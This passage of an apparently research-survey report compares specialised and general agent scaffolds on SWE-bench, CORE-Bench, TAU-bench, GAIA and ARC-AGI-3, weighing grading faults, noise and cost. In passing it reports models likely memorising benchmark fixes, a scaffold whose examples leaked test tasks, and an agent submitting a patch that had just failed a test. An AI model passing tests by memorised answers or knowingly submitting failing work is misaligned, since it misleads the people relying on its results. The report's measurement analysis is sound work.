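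Xia and colleagues report that OpenAI later used Agentless to present the coding results of o1, its first family of reasoning models. In the system card for o3-mini, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2025) warned that the model's scores were a lower bound and that more scaffolding could raise them substantially.

OpenAI later used its own agents for its headline results. Yang and colleagues list o1 at 48.9 per cent and o3-mini at 49.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless-style workflows, and the later o3 at 69.1 per cent with an in-house agent framework. A chart from OpenAI gives the same figures for o3-mini and o3. Because o3 was also a stronger model, the 20-point rise can't be attributed to the change of scaffold alone.

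### A specialist scaffold for machine-learning competitions

A similar comparison was made outside code repair on MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024. It consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. AIDE, a scaffold designed for this kind of work, keeps a tree of candidate programs, measures how well each one predicts, and prompts the model to improve a promising candidate or repair a broken one.

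GPT-4o earned a medal in roughly 9 per cent of the competitions with AIDE, 4 to 5 per cent with OpenHands and about 1 per cent with MLAB, another general-purpose agent. All three agents had up to 24 hours for each competition, but the general-purpose ones often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving. AIDE kept prompting the model for better programs until time ran out.

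The scaffolds therefore had equal budgets but used very different amounts of them. Some of AIDE's advantage may come from its tree search, and some from not letting the model stop. An evaluator could also keep the model working in a generic harness by sending a stock message that asks for another improvement. Without such a run, the difference between AIDE and OpenHands is best read as an upper estimate of what the tree search contributed.

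### From workflows back to agents

As models improved, fixed workflows lost much of their lead on SWE-bench. With GPT-4o, a fixed workflow had led SWE-agent by more than 15 points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Yang and colleagues list 50.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for an Agentless-style workflow with 40 patches and 40 tests, and 49.0 per cent for a single attempt by an agent. These figures come from different teams, and the two comparisons used different agent scaffolds, so the smaller gap could come from a better agent as well as a better model. Later Claude models reached 62.3 and then 72.7 per cent as agents, above the best workflow result that Yang and colleagues report, 60.4 per cent.

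That 60.4 per cent came from Kimi-Dev, which Yang and colleagues trained for the separate tasks of an Agentless-style pipeline. They started from an open 72-billion-parameter model and trained it on roughly 150 billion tokens, largely from real issues and code changes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote patches and tests and received a reward only when these worked.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that had learned to find faults, edit code and write tests one step at a time would become a better agent. They trained Kimi-Dev further on 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. Kimi-Dev then solved 48.6 per cent of Verified in a single attempt as an agent, about the same as in the workflow with one patch and one test.

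The earlier training made learning from those runs much more efficient. Kimi-Dev needed about 8 million tokens of agent examples to match the best single-attempt score that the original open model reached with about 400 million. It also kept improving after 70 steps, while the original model's progress slowed at around 50. Before seeing any agent examples, however, the fully trained model did worse as an agent than a version from before the reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the workflow's format.

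Kimi-Dev is a deliberate case of what the previous section called absorption, because skills that the workflow had imposed from outside became part of the model. The results of repeated attempts also fit this account. Ten attempts as an agent produced at least one correct patch for 74.0 per cent of the tasks, while the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8 per cent. But an agent's attempt could run to 100 steps, so ten of them may well have used more compute than 30 passes through the workflow.

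By 2026, a much simpler design had become a common baseline. Mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that Hu and colleagues extended, has only a command line and a plain ReAct loop. The SWE-bench team runs all models in it when comparing the models themselves. Its reported score with Claude Opus 4.5 is 76.8 per cent, about twice what Agentless achieved with GPT-4o. Most of that difference must come from the model, because the scaffold does less than SWE-agent did in 2024. The score doesn't show how much a good workflow would add to Opus 4.5, but Hu and colleagues found that scaffold gains have shrunk on bug repair, which suggests that it would not add much.

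Specialists can also add a few fixed rules to a general agent and leave the rest to the model. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with mini-SWE-agent. XFlow is a language for writing workflow rules that software can enforce. In the coding experiment, the agent could work in any order, but the software accepted a patch only after the agent had run and passed a relevant test. Specialists can put the same requirement in a prompt, but the model may fail to follow it during a long run.

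Li and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The login form no longer set a maximum length for the username field, and the agent found the right place to repair it. But it stored the length as text instead of a number, and a local test failed. Ordinary mini-SWE-agent submitted the patch anyway. XFlow blocked the submission and prompted the agent to keep working. The agent then changed the value back to a number, passed a test and submitted a patch that the hidden tests accepted.

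Across Verified, XFlow raised mini-SWE-agent's score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 77.4 to 79.8 per cent, a net gain of 12 tasks. Chance could account for a good part of this. If the two versions disagreed on 40 tasks, for example, chance would typically produce a difference of about six. Rejecting patches also gave the agent more time to work, so the result does not separate the effect of the compulsory check from that of the extra time. The check is not narrowly specialised either, because an evaluator could require a passing test in almost any coding task. Still, if the gain is real, it is informative that a model able to solve three-quarters of the benchmark sometimes submitted work that had just failed a test.

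### What builders' comparisons can show

Nearly all of these results come from people presenting a new system. They know their own scaffold well and usually spend months improving it. They have less reason to spend time on the baseline, and often run it with default settings or copy its score from a leaderboard. Even an honest comparison therefore tends to favour the new system.

Han and colleagues designed TDFlow for coding tasks in which the system is given the tests. One part of it proposes a patch, another investigates each failing test with a debugger, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass. In the experiment that used GPT-4.1 and supplied the normally hidden tests, TDFlow solved 88.8 per cent of SWE-bench Lite, far ahead of Agentless in second place. The developers of the other systems had assumed that the tests would stay hidden. Han and colleagues adapted each of those systems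 by adding the tests to the code and changing the prompts, but otherwise left the settings at their defaults. The experiment shows that TDFlow is good at satisfying tests that someone else has written. It is weaker evidence of how well a general agent would do if its builder had put the same effort into this version of the task.

The advantage did not carry over to ordinary bug repair. When TDFlow had to write its own tests, it solved 68 to 70 per cent of Verified, using GPT-5 for the repairs and Claude 4 Sonnet for the tests. Yang and colleagues list GPT-5 alone at 74.9 per cent in OpenAI's own agent framework. The two scores come from different set-ups, and OpenAI had reason to tune its agent, but they are not evidence that the specialised workflow revealed more of what GPT-5 could do.

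Builders also often develop their systems on the tasks they use for the final score. Xia and colleagues tried three ways of passing locations to the repair stage, which solved 85, 88 and 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, and reported the best as their headline result. They had a good reason to expect that method to work, but when several versions are compared on the same tasks, the best score is partly due to luck. Verified offers only a partial check, since it draws on the same 12 projects.

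*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined 79 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 99 on Verified, which came from 80 approaches. Most came from companies, and the rules do not require submitters to explain how they obtained their results. The top entries mostly used proprietary models, especially Claude 4 Sonnet. The study found no architecture that was consistently best, and both simple single-model systems and complex multi-agent ones got good results. If fixed workflows had a large and general advantage on these tasks, they should have dominated the top of the leaderboards.

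Builders' papers are more convincing when they remove parts of their own system one at a time, as Xia and colleagues did with the tests in Agentless, because the model, tasks and engineering effort then stay much the same between the versions compared. Results are also more convincing when someone without a stake repeats them. OpenAI's runs confirmed that Agentless was a strong scaffold for GPT-4o, though it scored lower than its builders had reported. Agentless probably had a real advantage over SWE-agent with that model, but the exact size of that advantage is much less certain.

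### Faults in the benchmark

The benchmark has also become a weaker measure. In 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped evaluating models on Verified, which it had helped to create. It had examined the 138 of 500 problems (27.6 per cent) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16 per cent of the whole set, even though professional developers had screened it. OpenAI also warned that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, because the code and its history are public.

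Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed". According to the page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable even though they come from the same evaluator.

Recent scores seem too high for models to have solved every problem honestly. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Opus 5 with only a command line, and its figures imply that the model solved about 484 of the 500 problems. Even if all 16 failures were among the 82 faulty problems, Opus 5 must have passed the tests on about 66 of them. Some of those tests reject only certain correct solutions, so a skilled model may pass by guessing what the developers wanted. It is also plausible that the model memorised the published fixes.

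Both faults affect comparisons between scaffolds. A test that requires an unstated detail can make a good scaffold look bad, particularly one that checks its patches against a reasonable reading of the issue. A model that has memorised the developers' fix needs little help in finding the fault or testing the repair, so a minimal agent will do about as well as an elaborate pipeline. When a model already solves 97 per cent of the tasks, no scaffold can add more than 3 points. The narrowing gap between workflows and simple agents on Verified is therefore only weak evidence of how they compare on bugs that models have never seen.

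## Leaderboards that run the same model in both kinds of scaffold

Someone who isn't presenting a new scaffold can make a fairer comparison by running each model in both kinds of scaffold, with the same tasks and grading. A team led from Princeton University maintains the largest public attempt, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, at least four of these models had been run in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

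For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues used at least one scaffold that earlier researchers had designed for that kind of task. They also built what they call a generalist agent and ran it on three of the benchmarks, with the same tools and general prompts each time. It uses smolagents, Hugging Face's open-source library for building agents. The agent revises its plan every four steps and stops after 200. Its tools include web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a command line, a file editor and a second model that can interpret images. For each benchmark, they added only what the agent needed to take part, such as instructions about the answer format.

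### Wins and margins

The paper gives usable comparisons for two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini. In each of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks, the agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The specialised scaffold is CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct the model towards this kind of work. SWE-bench Verified Mini is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and its specialised scaffold is SWE-agent, the coding agent that was the main rival to Agentless.

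CORE-Agent scored higher than the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 paired runs, and SWE-agent did so in 11 of 12. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 pairs. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist scaffolds sacrifice substantial accuracy to work across benchmarks.

| Model | CORE-Bench, generalist | CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent | SWE-bench, generalist | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
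| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 51% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 36% | 26% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 38% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 11% | 27% | 12% | 46% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 22% | 24% | 0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 36% | 27% | 2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9% | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Average of all 12 runs | 22% | 26% | 15% | 42% |

SWE-agent and CORE-Agent had similar numbers of wins, but SWE-agent's average lead was 27 points, while CORE-Agent's was 4 points, or about two tasks out of 45. If CORE-Agent and the generalist were equally good, CORE-Agent would still win at least nine of 12 runs about 7 per cent of the time.

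Most of these scores come from a single run, because Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to repeat them. Chance can change a score considerably. HAL's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* now lists an average of 61 per cent for two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent, with a range of 7 points either side, so one run scored 54 per cent and the other 68 per cent. A difference of a few points for any one model is therefore little evidence that one scaffold is better than the other.

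The budgets were not equal either. CORE-Agent's 12 runs cost about a third more in total than the generalist's, and SWE-agent's cost almost three times as much. The SWE-agent figure is too high because HAL counted cached text at full price instead of the discounted rate. Still, no one gave the generalist a larger budget to see whether it would catch up, so these leads are not specialisation gains in the strict sense.

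### The strength of the generalist

CORE-Agent and the generalist both use smolagents, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the specialised parts, and the gain there is small. SWE-agent is separate software, so its lead over the generalist reflects every difference between the two programs, including those unrelated to fixing bugs.

On SWE-bench, the generalist was a particularly poor baseline for the OpenAI models. It solved an average of 4 per cent of the tasks in five runs with them, against 48 per cent for SWE-agent. In four runs with Claude models, it averaged 34.5 per cent, against 53 per cent for SWE-agent. With o3, the generalist solved none of the 50 tasks at a cost of $586, while SWE-agent solved 23 for $483. Some feature of the generalist probably prevented OpenAI's models from completing or submitting their work, since it is hard to believe that o3 needed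 a specialised scaffold to fix even one bug. The problem did not affect every kind of task, because o4-mini at high reasoning was one of the best models with the generalist on CORE-Bench.

Kapoor and colleagues describe several ways in which such faults arise. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and their developers had to change the code. Some agents fail silently when they exceed a provider's rate limit, and the evaluation then counts the task as a wrong answer. The team fixed many of these problems, but they show why it is worth inspecting the scaffold before drawing conclusions about a model from a score near zero. The 27-point average on SWE-bench is best treated as an upper estimate of what SWE-agent's design contributes. The 18.5-point lead with Claude models is probably a closer estimate, though those runs also cost far more with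 SWE-agent.

The same model can also score quite differently in different specialised scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues tested two scaffolds designed for browsing. All four Claude runs did better in Browser-Use, while four of the five OpenAI runs did better in SeeAct. GPT-5 scored 42 per cent in SeeAct and 32 per cent in Browser-Use. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have underestimated some models by about as much as they might have with a poor general scaffold.

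CORE-Agent also had room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues looked for common mistakes using Docent, a tool in which language models search records of agents' runs. In 63 per cent of CORE-Agent's failed runs, the file containing the final answers had the wrong labels or data types. The same fault appeared in 28 per cent of successful runs, so it didn't always cause failure, and correcting it might only have exposed another error. But a builder who cared about this one benchmark would probably add the few lines of code needed to check the file's format before submission.

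### The leaked TAU-bench examples

The third comparison was on TAU-bench Airline, where the agent acts as a customer-service representative and must change bookings and issue refunds according to an airline's rules. Kapoor and colleagues first used the official repository's "few-shot" agent, which shows the model some worked examples before it starts. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they searched the records and found that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself, so they discarded all the results.

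The mistake is easier to make in a specialised scaffold than in a generic one. A specialised scaffold can legitimately include worked examples, and the benchmark is the most convenient place to find them, whereas a generic harness usually has no examples from the task. Final scores can't distinguish the resulting increase from a real specialisation gain. There is no sign that the benchmark's developers meant to cheat, and Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only because they examined what the agents had read. Outsiders often can't make that check on a builder's own scaffold, which may be secret.

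HAL replaced the few-shot agent with a simpler one that calls the airline's tools directly. The page *TAU-bench Airline* shows that the replacement outscored the generalist by 56 to 18 per cent with o4-mini at high reasoning, and by 44 to 18 per cent with DeepSeek V3. The generalist led by 56 to 44 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 54 to 50 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1. This is further evidence that HAL's generalist suited Claude models better than others. It also undermines any general claim that the benchmark's own scaffold scores higher. The test is weak, however, because HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page for TAU-bench Airline that 24 of the 50 tasks have faults in their grading or instructions.

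### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

In late November 2025, HAL published results for Claude Opus 4.5. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists CORE-Bench Hard scores of 33.3 per cent in the generalist scaffold and 42.2 per cent in CORE-Agent. The specialised scaffold was ahead by four tasks, in line with the earlier results. It was odd, though, that the older Opus 4.1 had scored higher in CORE-Agent, at 51.1 per cent.

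About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that he had got a far better result by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his work and then published an account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8 per cent under the original automatic grading and 95.5 per cent after the team corrected faults in the grading.

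The first increase, from 42.2 to 77.8 per cent, came from the scaffold. Claude Code solved 16 more tasks than CORE-Agent with the same model, tasks and grading rules. HAL puts the cost of the Claude Code run at $87 and the CORE-Agent run at $169, so extra spending doesn't explain the difference. Raising the reasoning setting to high in CORE-Agent left Opus 4.5's score at 42.2 per cent.

The second increase came from regrading. When the team built CORE-Bench, they ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those results. If all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation. These faults affected eight tasks, and the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers to all eight after checking them by hand. They removed a ninth task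 because the paper's data was no longer online. The percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the changes and 42 of 44 afterwards, so the automatic grader must already have accepted one of those nine answers.

Comparing 95.5 per cent with 42.2 per cent may overstate Claude Code's advantage, because HAL lists a regraded score only for the Claude Code run. The grader may also have rejected correct answers from CORE-Agent. But even if CORE-Agent had lost all eight tasks to faulty grading, it would have solved at most 27 of the remaining 44, or 61 per cent. That would leave Claude Code 34 points ahead, almost the same lead as before regrading.

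The team observes that such faults were hard to notice when the best agents solved about 20 per cent of the benchmark. Strong agents more often reach a correct answer in a way the grader's designers did not expect. Grading errors can therefore hide part of a good scaffold's advantage, and matter more as scores rise.

Other Claude models show a less consistent pattern. The scores below use the original grading and come from HAL's pages *CORE-Bench Hard*, *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*. The first two columns show results without extended reasoning.

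| Model | Generalist | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | not listed | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 35.6% | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 33.3% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 33.3% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The two leading scaffolds swap places with Opus 4.1, which scored 9 points, or four tasks, higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. That reversal may not be real, because at high reasoning Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 per cent in CORE-Agent, the same as in Claude Code. With single runs on 45 tasks, a four-task difference could easily be luck. The 16-task difference for Opus 4.5 is much harder to attribute to luck, and both Sonnet models also did considerably better in Claude Code.

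The HAL team was unsure of the cause and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The first hypothesis makes Sonnet 4's 18-point gain hard to explain if the tuning began with the 4.5 models. If the second were right, we would expect Opus 4.5 to do worse in CORE-Agent than in the generalist, which lacks those instructions, but it did slightly better.

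A third possibility is that something common to CORE-Agent and the generalist limited the newer models. Both use smolagents, and Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 in both. Task-specific prompts can't explain the drop, since it occurred with and without them. The library may have suited the newer models poorly, or Claude Code may have been a better program. HAL's scores aren't enough to decide between these explanations. Running Claude Code with another company's model, or Opus 4.5 in a well-made general agent that Anthropic did not build, would help to distinguish good engineering from tuning.

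The measured gain from specialisation depends heavily on the baseline. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scores 9 points higher than with HAL's generalist but 36 points lower than with Claude Code, a general product. The benchmark's creators built CORE-Agent themselves and knew the tasks as well as anyone, so the quality of the underlying agent can matter more than its fit to the task. Specialisation may still help on these tasks, since no one has tried adding CORE-Agent's knowledge of them to Claude Code.

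The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could be used to compare many models. After this result, they began to consider choosing scaffolds that work well with particular models. They also planned to test agents on a separate, undisclosed set of papers, in case scaffolds or models had adapted to the first set. HAL has since paused adding new models to its leaderboard, so it has no comparable pairs for 2026 models.

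### Differences among general scaffolds

Scores on SWE-bench Verified also vary between general scaffolds, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI. Gaps of that size could create or erase a specialised scaffold's lead. The best models now score close to 100 per cent, so the gaps between their scores can no longer be that large. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of a benchmark's set-up. For comparison, it ran the open model gpt-oss on 198 multiple-choice science questions with various prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

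Epoch AI also warns that the interface through which a scaffold reaches the model can affect scores. The interface may determine what information the model keeps from one step to the next. OpenAI reported improvements of up to 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, the Responses API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard one. HAL's agents used OpenAI's older interface, which may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models in both kinds of scaffold.

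### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Memory between steps made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which Rodionov tested a specialised agent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes games that require no language or outside knowledge. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people. The foundation's testing showed that humans could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

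The official harness was deliberately generic and had no special tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to two features of this harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which the model produces before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

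OpenAI wrote its own version that kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and uses the same two settings in its own products.

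In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship model under both conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, on games that ARC Prize does not publish in full. The Standard harness lets the model write visible notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

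| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. The Provider Adapter leads by 36 points when both harnesses use the maximum setting, and by about 80 when both use the low setting. It also cost less at every level, so its advantage did not come from a larger budget. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

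ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter depends on features that each company designs for its own models, so comparing companies on that score would partly compare those features.

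OpenAI objects that the same conditions may not suit every model equally. A model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning than a model that learned to keep good notes. The Standard harness is still the more consistent choice for ranking models, provided readers understand that it partly tests note-taking. The Provider Adapter is clearly better for judging what a user could achieve, because OpenAI's ordinary customers can use its features.

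Comparing scores from different kinds of scaffold is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

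Both harnesses are general, and the Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so its advantage comes from how it runs the model. A builder could have obtained most of that advantage by following OpenAI's instructions for developers, without knowing anything about ARC-AGI-3. Someone who specialised in the benchmark but kept the old memory settings might have worked for months to compensate for a fault that changing two settings could fix. The hidden games also limit how far anyone can specialise, because a builder can prepare for their common format but can't write rules for a game that no outsider has seen.

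A model can build some of its specialised tools itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners that supplies only a place to write and run code. During the test, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements, and checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with those of its human testers, who had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

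## Controlled experiments that change only the scaffold

HAL's results show how hard it is to say why one scaffold beats another when the two differ in many ways. To find out, several research groups ran controlled experiments in 2026 that kept the models, tasks and grading the same and changed either the whole scaffold or one part of it. Their results look contradictory. One study found a 28-point gap, while another found that switching to a new scaffold changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the old one.

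Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from what they changed and which tasks they used. Nearly all compared general scaffolds that differed in structure, such as a plain loop and a loop with a separate planning step. Only one came close to measuring the effect of specialisation, by adding task-specific and general helpers to the same scaffold.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose one model attempts the same n tasks in two scaffolds. Tasks that it solves in both, or in neither, don't affect the gap. If d is the share of tasks solved in only one scaffold and g is the gap between the scores, the 95 per cent interval around the gap is roughly

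g ± 1.96 × √((d − g²) / n)

The table shows the same 8-point gap at three sample sizes, with 20 per cent of the tasks solved in only one scaffold.

| Tasks | Solved only in A | Solved only in B | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 3 | 8 points | −4 to 20 |
| 150 | 21 | 9 | 8 points | 1 to 15 |
| 500 | 70 | 30 | 8 points | 4 to 12 |

With 50 tasks, the interval is about 12 points either side, and two equally good scaffolds would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. With 500 tasks, the interval narrows to about 4 points either side, and luck no longer plausibly explains the difference.

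Models also give different results when a run is repeated with nothing changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding product, then repeating many of the runs. They used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take an experienced developer more than an hour. A repeat run changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of these tasks. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13 per cent, and switching to another model changed 26 per cent.

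Thirteen per cent of 45 is about six tasks. If each is equally likely to favour either run, chance will typically produce a gap of two or three tasks, or about 5 points. Using more tasks reduces this noise, but a single run can still suggest a scaffold effect that a second run doesn't support. On 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

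### Task-specific and general subagents

Hu and colleagues' experiment with subagents on ProgramBench comes closest to testing specialisation. The subagents worked the same way in both versions. The main agent decided when to call one and remained responsible for the final program. Each subagent worked in the same folder with a limited set of tools, returned a structured report, and could not call further subagents.

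The two sets of subagents differed only in their roles. The general subagents covered the usual stages of software development, from analysing requirements to repairing defects, while the task-specific ones studied the reference program, compared the new program with it and reviewed the submission. The table shows how each set changed the results of plain mini-SWE-agent across all 200 tasks.

| Model and subagents | Score | Tool calls | Prompt tokens | Output tokens |
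|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, task-specific | +5.91 points | +116% | +7% | +54% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, general | lower | +51% | +10% | +45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, task-specific | +4.46 points | +73% | −10% | +30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, general | lower | +83% | +52% | +59% |

With DeepSeek, the general subagents used more tokens and made more tool calls than the task-specific ones but still lowered the score, so extra computation can't explain the task-specific subagents' advantage. With Qwen, the token counts were similar, but the task-specific subagents made many more tool calls. Hu and colleagues conclude that more tool use helps only when it is directed at the task.

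Hu and colleagues' records of failed runs suggest how their additions helped. Plain mini-SWE-agent sometimes ran the reference program over and over to investigate small details, then had to rush the rest of the work. At other times it tried a few inputs, assumed that it understood the program and barely tested its own version. Qwen made both mistakes less often with the task-specific subagents. When Hu and colleagues combined all their additions in a scaffold called NanoHarness, the number of trials of the reference program fell from 133 to 43 on one task, and the share of tests passed rose from 25 to 68 per cent. On another task, the number of trials rose from three to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

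The two sets of roles are not perfectly matched, however, because two of the three task-specific roles check the work, while most of the general ones produce it. A general reviewer might have achieved part of the gain. Comparing the new program with a reference is also a form of task-specific verification, possible only because ProgramBench supplies the reference. Hu and colleagues compared the two sets of roles on the whole benchmark, which left no unseen tasks for checking whether the roles suited ProgramBench in particular.

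The gain also looks smaller next to a better baseline. With Qwen, the score was 42.9 in plain mini-SWE-agent, 48.8 with the task-specific subagents and 50.3 in NanoHarness. OpenCode and Claude Code, which had no roles designed for ProgramBench, scored 51.7 and 52.3. The order was the same with DeepSeek. Specialisation therefore improved a minimal scaffold, but the result still scored below a good general product. No one has tried adding the task-specific roles to Claude Code.

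Claude Code also did best on ProgramBench with two models that Anthropic didn't make. Its large lead with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench could have come from good engineering or from tuning to Claude, but on ProgramBench good engineering seems to have been enough.

### Starace's large gaps on GAIA

The largest gap between complete scaffolds comes from Starace's experiment on GAIA. Starace registered the design and predictions in advance, then ran five models on 139 questions from the benchmark's two easier levels, with three attempts per question. The experiment compared three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. All three are general, so the experiment varied structure rather than specialisation.

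Starace planned 6,255 attempts, but 5,907 finished, largely because of the software fault described earlier. The fault mostly affected Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 82 per cent of its harder questions in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 79 per cent in the plan-first one. The main analysis counts missing attempts as wrong and finds a 14-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds. Leaving out the attempts affected by the fault widens the gap to 28 points, with Opus correctly answering 84 per cent of the harder questions in the best scaffold and 56 per cent in ReAct.

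The fault occurred when the model fetched a web page, so the excluded attempts may have involved more browsing than the rest. The true gap could lie between the two figures.

ReAct also had to operate a browser page by page, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace estimates that, excluding the affected attempts, the planner-actor-rater scaffold multiplied Opus's odds of a right answer by about 3.3 relative to ReAct, and the plan-first scaffold by about 3.6. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools and got similar results despite their different structures, so some or even most of the gap with ReAct may come from the tools. ReAct also made far more tool calls on the harder questions, averaging 22 across the five models against 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, as one might expect of an agent that has to click through pages.

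One of Starace's predictions did concern the fit between a scaffold and a kind of task, namely that planning first would help most with questions that come with a document, because the model has to work through the file in order. The data supported this in only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty level, and that result disappeared when the attempts affected by the fault were excluded. But only 16 questions had suitable documents, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit.

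### Small gaps between coding agents

The experiments on coding tasks mostly found smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three general coding agents, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks with two models. Depending on the agent, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48 and 50 per cent and MiniMax M2.5 between 38 and 46 per cent. The uncertainty interval around the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points. With so few tasks, the experiment can neither establish nor rule out a large scaffold effect.

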